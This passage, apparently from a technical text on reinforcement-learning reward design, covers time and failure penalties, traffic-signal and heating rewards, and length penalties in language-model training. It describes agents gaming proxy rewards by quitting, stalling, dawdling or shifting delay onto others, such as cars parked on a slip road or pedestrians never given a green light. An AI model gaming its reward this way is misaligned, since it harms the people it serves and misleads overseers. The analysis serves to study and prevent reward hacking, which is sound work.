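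Cals and colleagues remark that too large a penalty for infeasible actions produces an agent that acts as little as possible. They give no data for this, and the penalty isn't for time, but the effect is plausible. At 0.005 points each, 200 infeasible actions cancel the final reward. An untrained agent choosing among 31 actions could easily make that many mistakes while working through several hundred orders. At ten times the penalty, 20 mistakes would be enough.

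Their design also includes two rules to discourage stalling. Waiting counts as infeasible whenever the agent could process an order, and orders left over at the end count as late. A designer can copy both rules without changing the penalty for ordinary delay.

### How large a failure charge has to be

A careful agent can avoid every failure in some tasks but not in others. For tasks where it can, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied in *Safe Value Functions* how large the failure penalty has to be before the best policy avoids failure whenever it can.

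A finite penalty is provably enough to make the best policy avoid failure if there is a limit, T_f, on how long the agent can postpone a failure that has become unavoidable. In theory, a larger penalty does no harm, because the best policy never incurs it. The penalty needed depends on T_f and on τ (tau), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, with a discount factor of e^(−1/τ) per unit of time. Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives after T_f to e^(−T_f/τ) of its size, so the designer has to multiply it by e^(T_f/τ) to compensate.

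Massiani and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the charges stop. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, then hits the floor and breaks. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units. With τ at 1, the smallest sufficient penalty is

(2 − e^(−5)) × e^(T_f) − 1

The penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, 295 if it lasts 5, and about 43,900 if it lasts 10, even though the damage at the bottom is the same in all three cases.

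Looking further ahead reduces the failure penalty the robot needs, but only up to a point. With a fall of 1 unit, raising τ from 0.2 to 1 cuts the required penalty from 59 to 4.4. At a τ of 20 it rises again to 5.7, because the robot gives more weight to the negative rewards it will collect while crossing the shelf. In general, any negative reward that the agent collects while behaving safely can raise the failure penalty it needs. A time penalty is one such reward, so a designer who increases it should also recalculate the failure penalty.

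The coding assistant, for example, might delete a backup that nobody needs until 500 minutes later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a penalty applied when the backup is needed would have to be about 150 times larger than one applied at the deletion to have the same effect. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable, which here is the deletion, so that the penalty doesn't have to be so large.

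The theorem covers systems without randomness and agents that find the exact best policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that it may not hold for policies stored in neural networks, and that a huge penalty can make exploration worse in practice. They also expect penalties to distort behaviour when the agent could fail whatever it does. Most repairs carry that risk, so the quitting condition, which allows for bad luck, is usually a better guide for them.

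### Rewards that teach an agent to stay

Without a time penalty or discounting, an agent has no reason to finish soon if it is sure to finish eventually. The homework solutions describe a chess knight that has to reach one corner of the board and gets a reward only on arrival. Every legal move has the same value, so moving at random is an optimal policy. A small penalty for each move, or a discount factor, makes the knight take the shortest route, which is never more than six moves.

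A positive reward per step is worse, because it can make finishing worth less than continuing. Designers sometimes add one as a survival bonus, for example to teach a walking robot not to fall over. If the bonus is b per step and the discount factor is γ, an endless run earns a discounted total of b / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 gives a total of 10 points, as much as the finished job in the quitting example. A bonus of 0.2 gives 20 points, so the agent will avoid finishing the job if it can.

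When there is a time limit, an agent may stall and still finish the job. Without discounting, an agent that gets a bonus of 0.1 per step and 10 points for finishing within 500 steps does best to wait until the last few steps and then finish. It collects about 50 points for waiting and 10 for the work. The stalling would not show up in a record of completed jobs.

The problem can appear even when nobody intended a bonus. Suppose a program scores each step from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the work of a skilled person. A skilled run takes 20 steps at 0.9 each, a slow and clumsy run takes 100 steps at 0.4 each, and a third run quits after one step that scores 0.1. The designer might notice that the clumsy run has the highest total and subtract 1 from every score, so that all the rewards are negative.

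| Scoring | Skilled, 20 steps | Clumsy, 100 steps | Quits after 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 per step | 18 | 40 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 0 per step | −2 | −60 | −0.9 |
| 0 to 1, every run counted to 100 steps | 98 | 40 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 0, every run counted to 100 steps | −2 | −60 | −99.9 |

The first scoring rewards dawdling and the second rewards quitting, although both rank individual steps in the same order. This happens because both assign a value of zero to a run that has ended, so an agent does better by continuing when all the rewards are positive and by ending the run when they are all negative.

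The last two rows assign scores to the steps after a run ends. Each remaining step up to 100 gets the top score after a success and the bottom score after quitting. Every run now has the same length, and Knox notes that adding a constant to each step is harmless in that case. A designer who learns a reward from examples can't easily choose its sign, and so needs to decide explicitly how to score the steps after each kind of exit.

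### Time limits the agent cannot see

Most training programs stop a run after a fixed number of steps. Sometimes this limit is part of the task, like a deadline, and the agent needs to observe how many steps remain. On the grid, if only three moves remain, an agent two squares to the right of the start has to take the short cut to have any chance of reaching the good exit, but with a hundred moves left, it has time to take the long way.

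Other limits exist only to keep training manageable. The real assistant might have no time limit, while each practice run stops at 120 minutes so that the next can begin. The program may wrongly treat this cut-off as a real ending and record nothing after it.

Hahsler's code shows how a move limit affects the recorded return. He draws a policy at random and runs it 1,000 times from the start of the grid, with a limit of 100 moves. Every run returns −4, which is 100 moves at −0.04 each. That policy can never reach an exit from the start, so without the limit its losses would grow forever. If the bad exit were worth −10, a program that used the −4 as the policy's value would rank wandering above leaving.

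A large penalty for quitting can create the same problem. Suppose an agent loses 50 points for quitting or failing and 0.1 for each step, with no extra penalty for running out of time after 400 steps. If it can't do the task, it loses 50 by quitting and 40 by waiting until time runs out, so it stalls. Giving the time-out the same penalty as other failures removes this incentive.

Hidden time limits also distort an agent's value estimates when rewards are positive. An agent that earns 1 point per step for keeping a pole balanced, with a discount factor of 0.99, should value a steady pole at 100. If training stops at 200 steps and the program counts no reward after that, a steady pole is worth 87 at the start of a run and 1 on the last step. The agent gets contradictory evidence about identical situations, so its estimates become noisy and too low.

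When a time limit is only a convenience, the fix is to use the agent's own estimate of what the interrupted run would have gone on to earn, instead of zero. After a real ending, such as a dropped pole or a finished repair, the future reward is still zero. The training record therefore has to distinguish between the two cases, and a common mistake is to mark both as "done".

### Signs in the training records

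All these faults can go unnoticed if the return is the only measure, because training raises it whether or not the agent is doing what people want. In the quitting example with no penalty for quitting, an agent that attempts every job has an average return of −25 and completes half the jobs. As it learns to quit, its average return rises to 0 while its completion rate falls from 50% to 0.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which the two measures diverged. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets repeatedly as they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. The problem was a missing reward term rather than a mis-set weight, but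 recording finished races alongside the score would have revealed it.

A sudden fall in run length can mean that the agent has become skilled or that it is quitting, so the designer has to check how the runs end. The agent is getting faster if successful exits become more common as runs get shorter, but if it gives up or fails more often instead, the time penalty is probably too large or the penalty for those exits too small. On the grid, with a step reward below −1.6284, runs from the risky square shorten to an average of 2.5 moves, and almost all of them end at the bad exit.

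Rising run length needs the same check. A walking robot's runs should get longer as it learns to stay upright, but an assistant whose repairs keep getting longer may be collecting a bonus or avoiding a large penalty for exiting. If runs cluster at the time limit, that suggests the agent is stalling until time runs out. If many runs succeed just before the limit, the agent may be delaying work it could have delivered much earlier.

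Average job length can hide a split between short and long jobs. If half the jobs end immediately and half take 300 steps, the mean is 150 steps, even though no job has that length. Recording length separately for each kind of exit avoids this, as does recording each reward term before the weights are applied. If average return rises because the agent spends less time on each job, while the value it delivers falls, the agent is probably rushing or quitting. This pattern can show up well before the completion rate reaches zero.

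## When the waiting or discomfort falls on other people: traffic, buildings and shared services

When an assistant quits or stalls, the person who gave it the job is let down and will probably notice. A traffic signal or heating controller serves many people at once, so it can raise its return by shifting delay or discomfort from one group to another. The group made worse off may be small, and the average delay or discomfort can fall even as that group's rises.

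### The car that never merged

Pan and colleagues built four simulated environments to study what faulty rewards do as agents become more capable. The environments were motorway traffic, a city's COVID restrictions (with data from Austin, Texas), insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each one and scored them on the true objective. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

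In the best-known task, the agent drives cars that must merge from a slip road onto a motorway full of simulated human drivers. The true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. The far more numerous drivers on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose while the people in the stopped cars waited.

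An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one car is waiting to merge into a line of 19. If it merges, all 20 cars average 20 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 average 25 while it stands still, so the average speed across all 20 is higher, at 23.75. Over a kilometre, every trip takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it doesn't, 19 trips take 40 seconds each, but after ten minutes the last driver has already spent 600 seconds, so the average is 68 seconds and rising. A larger weight on average speed would only strengthen the incentive to stay on the slip road.

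### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Pan and colleagues recorded whether the true objective got worse as the networks grew, and whether it did so suddenly.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Got worse | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
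| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No | No |
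| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

Four of the nine proxies were misweighted. One of these did harm, and the other three appear harmless. Of the five proxies with a different fault, four did harm.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a misweighted reward still penalises every outcome that matters. If commute time has any weight at all, each extra minute a driver is stuck on a slip road lowers the return. But a wrong measure can keep improving while the real outcome gets worse. Small errors in a weight also tend to have no effect unless they switch the agent from one kind of behaviour to another, as the four-option repair example showed.

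Nine proxies are too few to show that misweighting is usually safe, though, and the result depends on how wrong Pan and colleagues made each weight. Their data also casts doubt on two of the harmless cases. In one of them, Riverraid, the true objective was to stay alive while flying smoothly. The agent trained on the misweighted proxy improved on both the proxy and the true objective at first, but its true score fell with further training. The "No" in the table therefore applies to larger networks but not to longer training.

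The other doubtful case is acceleration. Pan and colleagues later labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic, and 7 of the 10 they labelled for a misweighting on the merging road were problematic. This misweighting is probably the acceleration one, because lane changes matter mainly in their other traffic task, where four lanes narrow to one. They labelled each policy by comparing its true score with the other policies' scores, so a policy can be problematic even if scores don't fall steadily as networks grow.

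In two of the remaining cases, the agents burdened people whom the reward left out. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled up. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but Pan and colleagues expect the public to resent restrictions without visible infections. The larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The agents used more than that for each visit they avoided, so a patient short of money would have been worse off.

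Checking that the proxy was positively correlated with the true objective would not have caught most of these faults, because it was in most of the harmful cases. In the environments tested, only the speed proxy on the merging road was negatively correlated with the true objective.

### Sudden changes and how to detect them

In four of the five harmful cases, the true score dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Changing a weight can cause similar jumps in behaviour, but here the reward stays the same and the larger network lets the agent find a new policy. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little warning of the drop.

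Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without using the true objective. Their detectors start from a trusted policy that a person has judged acceptable. At regular intervals during a run, a detector measures the difference between the probabilities that the trusted policy and the new policy give to each action. It then combines these differences into a score by taking their mean or range.

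They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Detectors based on the mean difference reached 81.0% for the misweighting on the merging road and 88.9% for the one at the bottleneck. These figures come from very few policies. The merging road had 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, and the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. At the bottleneck, it ordered 24 of 27 pairs correctly.

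For the speed proxy, the same detectors scored 52.7% and 55.4%, barely better than guessing, while a detector based on the range scored 71.4%. For the COVID proxy that ignored political cost, scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.1%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A designer doesn't know in advance which fault her reward has, so she can't choose the detector that suits it.

Researchers still use these environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that proxies from the benchmark can produce policies far from the best available. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adapts the traffic and COVID simulations. Both papers are about remedies, so the evidence for sudden changes with network size still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

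### What a traffic signal should measure

Drivers want short journeys, but travel time makes an awkward reward for a traffic signal. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, point out that nobody can measure a journey until it ends, by which time several signals have influenced it. Designers therefore use quantities that sensors can report sooner:

- queue length, the number of vehicles standing still
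- waiting time, how long those vehicles have been standing
- delay, the time lost compared with driving at the speed limit, which includes slow movement
- average speed, usually as a fraction of the limit
- throughput, the number of vehicles that have cleared the junction since the last decision

Queue length has the clearest theoretical support. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, prove that, without discounting, keeping queues short is the same as keeping average travel time short. The reasoning is the same as for open cases and cycle time in an office, and it gives

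average travel time = (duration × average queue) / number of cars + driving time on a clear road

If a queue averages 5 cars over an hour in which 900 cars pass, the average wait is 3,600 × 5 / 900 = 20 seconds per car. This average is the same however unevenly the waiting is divided among the cars.

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared these measures at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of camera data, trained ten agents on each reward and kept the best of each ten. The table gives average waiting times in seconds for some of the rewards at three levels of traffic.

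| Reward | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Total queue, squared | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
| Delay | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Waiting time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Standard UK controller | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

Agents rewarded for low waiting times made people wait longer than agents rewarded for speed, even though waiting time was the measure of success. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that waiting time is harder to learn from because it also depends on the past, while speeds and queues describe the present moment. Agents rewarded for throughput, which adds points for cars that leave but subtracts none for cars that stay, did worst.

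Rewarding the change in waiting time, as several earlier studies did, should in theory lead to the same policy as penalising the waiting time itself. If x is the total waiting time at each decision and γ is the discount factor, the discounted sum of the improvements over a long run is

x₀ − (1 − γ) × (x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …)

The agent can't change the starting value x₀, and the rest is the ordinary penalty multiplied by a positive constant. So the gap between 11.88 and 16.59 seconds probably reflects how well the agents learned rather than a difference in what the two rewards encourage.

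### How a side road gets no green light

Changing the lights always wastes time. According to Wei and colleagues, the yellow light and the pause with every light red last 3 to 6 seconds, and then the main road has to stop. An agent that adds up everyone's waiting has to weigh these delays against the wait on the side road.

Suppose each waiting car subtracts 1 point per second and a single car is on the side road. Letting it out adds 80 car-seconds of waiting on the main road, spread evenly over the next 15 seconds. Without discounting, the agent lets the car out if it would otherwise wait more than 80 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.98 per second, even a wait that never ends subtracts only 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50 points. Stopping the main road subtracts about 70, so the agent leaves the car waiting. If a second car pulls up behind it, leaving both there indefinitely subtracts 100 points,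 so the agent changes the light.

A side-road weight above 1.4 would also get the lone driver out. Smaller increases make no difference to her.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) found a severe case of this when they added pedestrians to the Manchester junction. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, they tested 30 rewards of the form

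reward = a × vehicle part + b × pedestrian part, with a + b = 1

The table gives average waits in seconds for some of them. Normal traffic is 1,714 vehicles an hour and peak traffic is 2,117.

| Reward | Pedestrian weight | Vehicles, normal | Pedestrians, normal | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50% | 6.39 | 849.52 | 8.59 | 849.52 |
| Delay | 80% | 8.39 | 46.78 | 11.52 | 78.91 |
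| Delay | 95% | 7.92 | 26.21 | 11.38 | 30.30 |
| Waiting time | 50% | 7.80 | 41.05 | 14.65 | 110.34 |
| Waiting time | 95% | 8.26 | 19.00 | 16.51 | 19.24 |
| Queue length | Equal | 7.87 | 16.47 | 10.68 | 17.73 |
| Average speed and pedestrians waiting | Equal | 7.86 | 14.79 | 12.34 | 15.43 |
| Standard UK controller | None | 10.62 | 38.36 | 18.73 | 51.62 |

When the reward weighted drivers' and pedestrians' delays equally, drivers had the shortest waits in the study and pedestrians waited 14 minutes on average. Each run lasted half an hour, so if pedestrians arrived at a steady rate and the crossing never turned green, their average wait would be 15 minutes. The 14-minute average was also the same at every level of traffic. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton conclude that the agent rarely, if ever, let pedestrians cross.

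Raising the pedestrian weight to 95% saved each pedestrian 823 seconds and added 1.5 seconds to each driver's wait. That lowers the combined waiting time unless there are more than about 540 vehicles for every pedestrian, which at this junction would mean fewer than two pedestrians per half-hour run. So even if a second of a driver's time counts the same as a second of a pedestrian's, holding the pedestrians back was almost certainly a mistake. (The comparison is rough, because the delay term also counts slow driving.)

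The weights alone therefore don't explain the result, and the agent's design probably contributed. Its discount factor was 0.8 per decision, so a penalty of 1 at every decision added up to only 5, even if it continued forever. The agent also observed only the last 12 seconds of sensor data, including whether someone had pressed the crossing button, so it couldn't tell a pedestrian who had waited 15 seconds from one who had waited ten minutes, although the penalties for those waits were very different. A weight of 95% partly makes up for what the agent can't observe, so it isn't a measure of the value of a pedestrian's time.

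The rewards based on queue length and average speed worked well with equal weights. The speed reward scales both of its parts to between 0 and 1, so neither can dominate the other. Its published formula adds the pedestrian part instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a mistake, since an agent trained on that version would earn more reward by keeping pedestrians waiting.

### How much a small change in weight matters

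Wei and colleagues warn that "minor differences in the weight setting could lead to dramatically different results", and that there is no principled way to choose the weights. The warning comes from experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who combined queue length and waiting time in different proportions. Both quantities rise and fall with travel time, but the combinations gave very different results. Zheng and colleagues then dropped the weights and used queue length alone.

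The Manchester figures support part of this. Raising the weight on pedestrian delay from 50% to 80% cut the average wait from 850 seconds to 47, and raising it from 80% to 95% saved another 21 seconds. But neither change in weight is small. At 80%, a second of a pedestrian's time counts four times as much as a second of a driver's, and at 95% it counts 19 times as much.

Giving a group more weight in the reward doesn't always help that group. Under the throughput reward, raising the pedestrian weight from 50% to 80% and then 95% increased pedestrians' average wait from 24 seconds to 52 and then 101. That reward counts the people who cross but has no penalty for keeping them waiting, so a larger pedestrian weight doesn't necessarily shorten anyone's wait.

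*Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions* (2023) gives heavy vehicles, buses and light vehicles separate weights in the reward. After tuning the weights, the researchers multiplied each weight's distance from 1 by 1.1, 0.9 or 1.7, so a tuned weight of 3 would become 3.2, 2.8 or 4.4. Rewards based on waiting time were less robust to these changes than rewards based on pressure, which is the number of vehicles on the roads into a junction minus the number on the roads out of it.

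A signal can also push its queues onto the next junction. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) varies the weight each signal gives to its own traffic relative to its neighbours'. Of the nine weights tested, a weight of 2 gave the shortest queues, the least delay and the lowest fuel use. A weight of 0 was the worst, because each signal then gave no weight to its own junction. At 1,000, each signal in effect gave no weight to its neighbours, and the results were also uncompetitive.

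### Heating and household energy

A heating controller usually trades the energy bill against discomfort:

reward = −energy cost − w × discomfort

Suppose people want a room at 21°C, each degree of heating costs 10 cents an hour, and discomfort is the number of degrees below 21. If the comfort weight w is below 10 cents per degree-hour, every degree of heating lowers the agent's reward, so it leaves the heating off. If w is above 10 cents, the agent heats the room to 21°C.

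Squaring the discomfort gives intermediate temperatures. The agent then maximises its reward by leaving the room 5/w degrees too cold. It settles at 16°C when w is 1, 20°C when w is 5 and 20.9°C when w is 50. When w is zero, the heating stays off. When w is very large, the agent will use almost any amount of energy to remove the last tenth of a degree, and if the reward also counts hours when the room is empty, it will do so then too, with no benefit to anyone.

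The person who pays for heating is often not the one who feels the cold. In a flat where the landlord pays, w determines how much of the landlord's money the agent will spend on the tenant's comfort. A controller that measures a building's average temperature can also miss discomfort, because one room at 18°C and another at 24°C average 21°C, which gives a discomfort of zero.

Sharing one room raises the same problem as sharing a junction. Suppose two people in an office want 19°C, a third wants 23°C, and energy is free. The sum of everyone's distances from their preferred temperature is lowest at 19°C, which leaves the third person four degrees too cold all day. Minimising the sum of squared distances gives 20.3°C, and minimising the largest distance gives 21°C.

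In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) trained agents to manage energy for a simulated neighbourhood that shares a small hydroelectric plant. The smaller version had 20 households, 5 offices and a school. Each building had its own agent, which decided how much energy to use, store, buy or sell. There was usually too little local energy for everyone, so a building that took all it wanted would leave less for the others.

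Each extreme has a trivial solution. An agent rewarded only for avoiding overconsumption can use nothing at all, and one rewarded only for its own building's comfort can take as much as possible. Chaput and colleagues tried two ways of combining the goals:

- sum = 0.8 × restraint + 0.2 × comfort
- product = restraint × comfort

Restraint is the part of the reward that falls when the neighbourhood overconsumes. Suppose it scores 0.9 and comfort scores 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.74, so a household with almost no comfort still gets a good reward. The product is only 0.09, because in a product a high score on one goal can't make up for a low score on the other.

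The difference between the sum and the product is clearest when every gain in comfort lowers restraint by the same amount. If comfort is x and restraint is 1 − x, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6x, so the agent does best by providing no comfort. The product, x × (1 − x), is highest when both are 0.5. Multiplying either factor by a constant doesn't change where the product is highest, so weights have to enter as exponents. For example, raising restraint to the power 0.8 and comfort to the power 0.2 moves the best level of comfort to 0.2. The factors also have to stay positive, because two negative scores would give a positive product.

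Chaput and colleagues' most successful learning method scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on the sum and between 0.81 and 0.85 on the product. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so they don't show which reward treated households better. All the runs with the sum used the same weights, so the results also don't show where between the two extremes behaviour would change.

Chaput and colleagues also tested a reward for equity based on the Hoover index, which is the share of total comfort that would have to move from better-off buildings to worse-off ones to make them all equal. The same learning method averaged a perfect equity score of 1.00 in all four versions of the neighbourhood. However, a neighbourhood where every building has 20% of the comfort it wants is just as equal as one where every building has 90%. An equity reward therefore needs to be combined with one for comfort, as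 the researchers do in one of their later tests.

### Whose time counts

Adding up waiting times treats ten people who each wait a minute the same as one person who waits ten minutes. The table shows three ways a traffic signal might divide the waiting among ten drivers.

| Allocation | Total wait (seconds) | Sum of squared waits | Longest wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nine wait 10 seconds, one waits 200 | 290 | 40,900 | 200 |
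| B: all ten wait 30 seconds | 300 | 9,000 | 30 |
| C: nine wait 10 seconds, one waits 40 | 130 | 2,500 | 40 |

If a signal can achieve only A or B, an agent that minimises total waiting time will choose A, because it saves 10 seconds overall, even though one driver waits more than three minutes. An agent penalised for squared waits or for the longest wait will choose B.

The longest wait is a poor penalty by itself because it depends only on the worst-off person. It ranks B above C, although B triples the wait of nine drivers to save the tenth driver 10 seconds. Adding k times the longest wait to the total wait avoids the problems of using either measure alone. Any k between about 0.06 and 17 ranks C first, B second and A last, so the designer doesn't need to set k precisely.

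The penalty has to square each person's wait, and it is easy to square something else instead. The squared-queue reward in the Manchester studies uses the total number of vehicles waiting. With ten cars queuing on the main road, one car on a side road adds 11² − 10² = 21 to the penalty, whether it has been there for five seconds or five minutes. Squaring each road's queue separately is worse for the lone driver, whose car then adds only 1. In the study with pedestrians, squaring the queues slightly lengthened pedestrians' average wait in normal traffic, from 16.5 seconds to 18.6.

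The designer also has to decide whether to count vehicles or people. A reward that counts vehicles treats a bus with 40 passengers as equal to a car with one. Counting people would make that bus worth about 26 cars, based on the American figure of 1.52 people per car used earlier for valuing delays. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest weighting vehicles by their expected number of passengers, but did not test this.

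Counting people is harder at a crossing, where the sensors in their study could detect that somebody was waiting but not how many people were. The time since someone pressed the button is easier to record. If the first person to arrive presses it, nobody has waited longer than that, so penalising the square of this time helps protect pedestrians from very long waits without counting them.

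## Length and delay penalties in language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, often thousands of tokens, while the user waits. A developer who wants faster answers can add a length penalty, which subtracts from the reward for every token.

Token counts track waiting time closely when a model handles one request at a time. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Its answers averaged 400 tokens and took 3.1 seconds. After training cut the average to 115 tokens, they took 0.97 seconds, so the time per token hardly changed.

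Token count is a worse measure of elapsed time for agents that use tools. A ten-token command might start a test suite that takes half an hour to finish. Running two searches in parallel uses as many tokens as running them one after the other, but takes half the time. Token counts also exclude the minutes a developer spends idle after the agent has asked her a question.

### Charging every answer or only correct ones

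Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token costs λ (lambda) points. A designer can charge every answer, or charge only the correct ones:

every answer: reward = correct − λ × length

correct answers only: reward = correct × (1 − λ × length)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two forms treat hard problems very differently, though they look similar. On a hard problem, for example, going from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens might raise the chance of success from 2% to 10%.

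| Form | Average reward, 1,000 tokens | Average reward, 3,000 tokens | Short answer is better when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 0.02 − 1,000λ | 0.10 − 3,000λ | 0.00004 |
| Correct answers only | 0.02 − 20λ | 0.10 − 300λ | 0.00029 |

With λ = 0.00007, the first form gives −0.05 for the short attempt and −0.11 for the long one. An empty answer gets 0, so the model does best by abandoning the problem. The same condition leads to quitting on the grid, with steps in place of tokens. The second form gives 0.019 for the short attempt and 0.079 for the long one, so the model still attempts the problem.

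On easy problems the two forms nearly agree, because nearly every answer is correct and so is penalized under both. If the extra 2,000 tokens raise success from 90% to 92%, the short answer becomes better once the penalty per token exceeds 0.00001 under the first form and about 0.000011 under the second.

Penalising the length of every answer describes a user's loss more faithfully, since she waits just as long for a wrong answer. At a λ of 0.00007, a correct answer is worth about 14,300 tokens. The longer attempt uses 2,000 tokens to gain 8 percentage points of accuracy, or 25,000 tokens per extra correct answer. If a correct answer is worth 14,300 tokens to the user, the model is right to give up.

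The main reason to penalize time only on correct answers is that a model that learns to quit early gets little practice at hard problems during training. The drawback is that a model with no chance of solving a problem has no incentive to stop, so the user waits longer for a wrong answer.

### How normalising can erase a weight

The size of λ may not matter in the way the designer intends. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and compares them with each other. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

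advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division puts every group's advantages on a similar scale, whatever the size of its rewards.

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising rewards by a group's standard deviation can cancel out the weight of a length penalty. Suppose a group has three answers, all correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the penalty is λ per token. The shortest answer earns 1,000λ more than the average, and the standard deviation is 816λ. Its advantage is 1,000λ / 816λ, or 1.22, and stays the same even if the designer cuts λ to a thousandth of its size.

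The weight matters in a group with both right and wrong answers. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5. With a λ of 0.00001, being 1,000 tokens shorter then raises a correct answer's advantage by 0.02. In the all-correct group, the same difference in length raises it by 1.22, about sixty times as much.

The same cancellation happens when every answer in a group is wrong and the penalty applies to wrong answers too. The shortest answer is then reinforced at full strength just for being short. It is safer to penalise only correct answers, because all the rewards in such a group are then zero and the model learns nothing from it.

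How often this happens depends on the question's difficulty. With 16 answers per question, 72% of groups contain no correct answer when the model has a 2% chance of success on each answer. This falls to 19% at a 10% chance and under 3% at 20%. When the chance is 95%, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups. The designer's weight therefore has the least effect on the easiest questions and, under the every-answer form, on the hardest.

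One fix, used by Wei and colleagues, is to normalise correctness and length separately before weighting them. They also change the weights during training, reasoning that a good balance at the start is unlikely to stay good as the model improves.

### A study of collapse

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a length penalty works for a while and then ruins the model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO for 1,200 steps and tested it on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition math problems. Every run in the table gave a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. The runs differed in β, the weight on the length of wrong answers. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

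| Weight on wrong answers (β) | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

The untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens. At step 400, all five runs produced answers 16% to 50% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. But by the end of training, four of the five had lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

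Lee and colleagues conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse more or less inevitable, and that removing the penalty is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. They argue that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty pushes wrong answers to be a little shorter at every step, and these reductions add up. In groups where every answer is wrong, they argue that normalising magnifies small differences in length, and that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge.

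The claim that advantages explode when lengths are close can't be right as stated. Under the paper's own equation, the advantage for a group of two is exactly 1 however close the lengths are, and for a group of 16 it cannot exceed √15, or about 3.9. The cancellation described in *LEAD* is enough to explain why a tiny weight could do damage even with these limits.

The sign of the penalty is a bigger problem. The reward that Lee and colleagues print for these runs is

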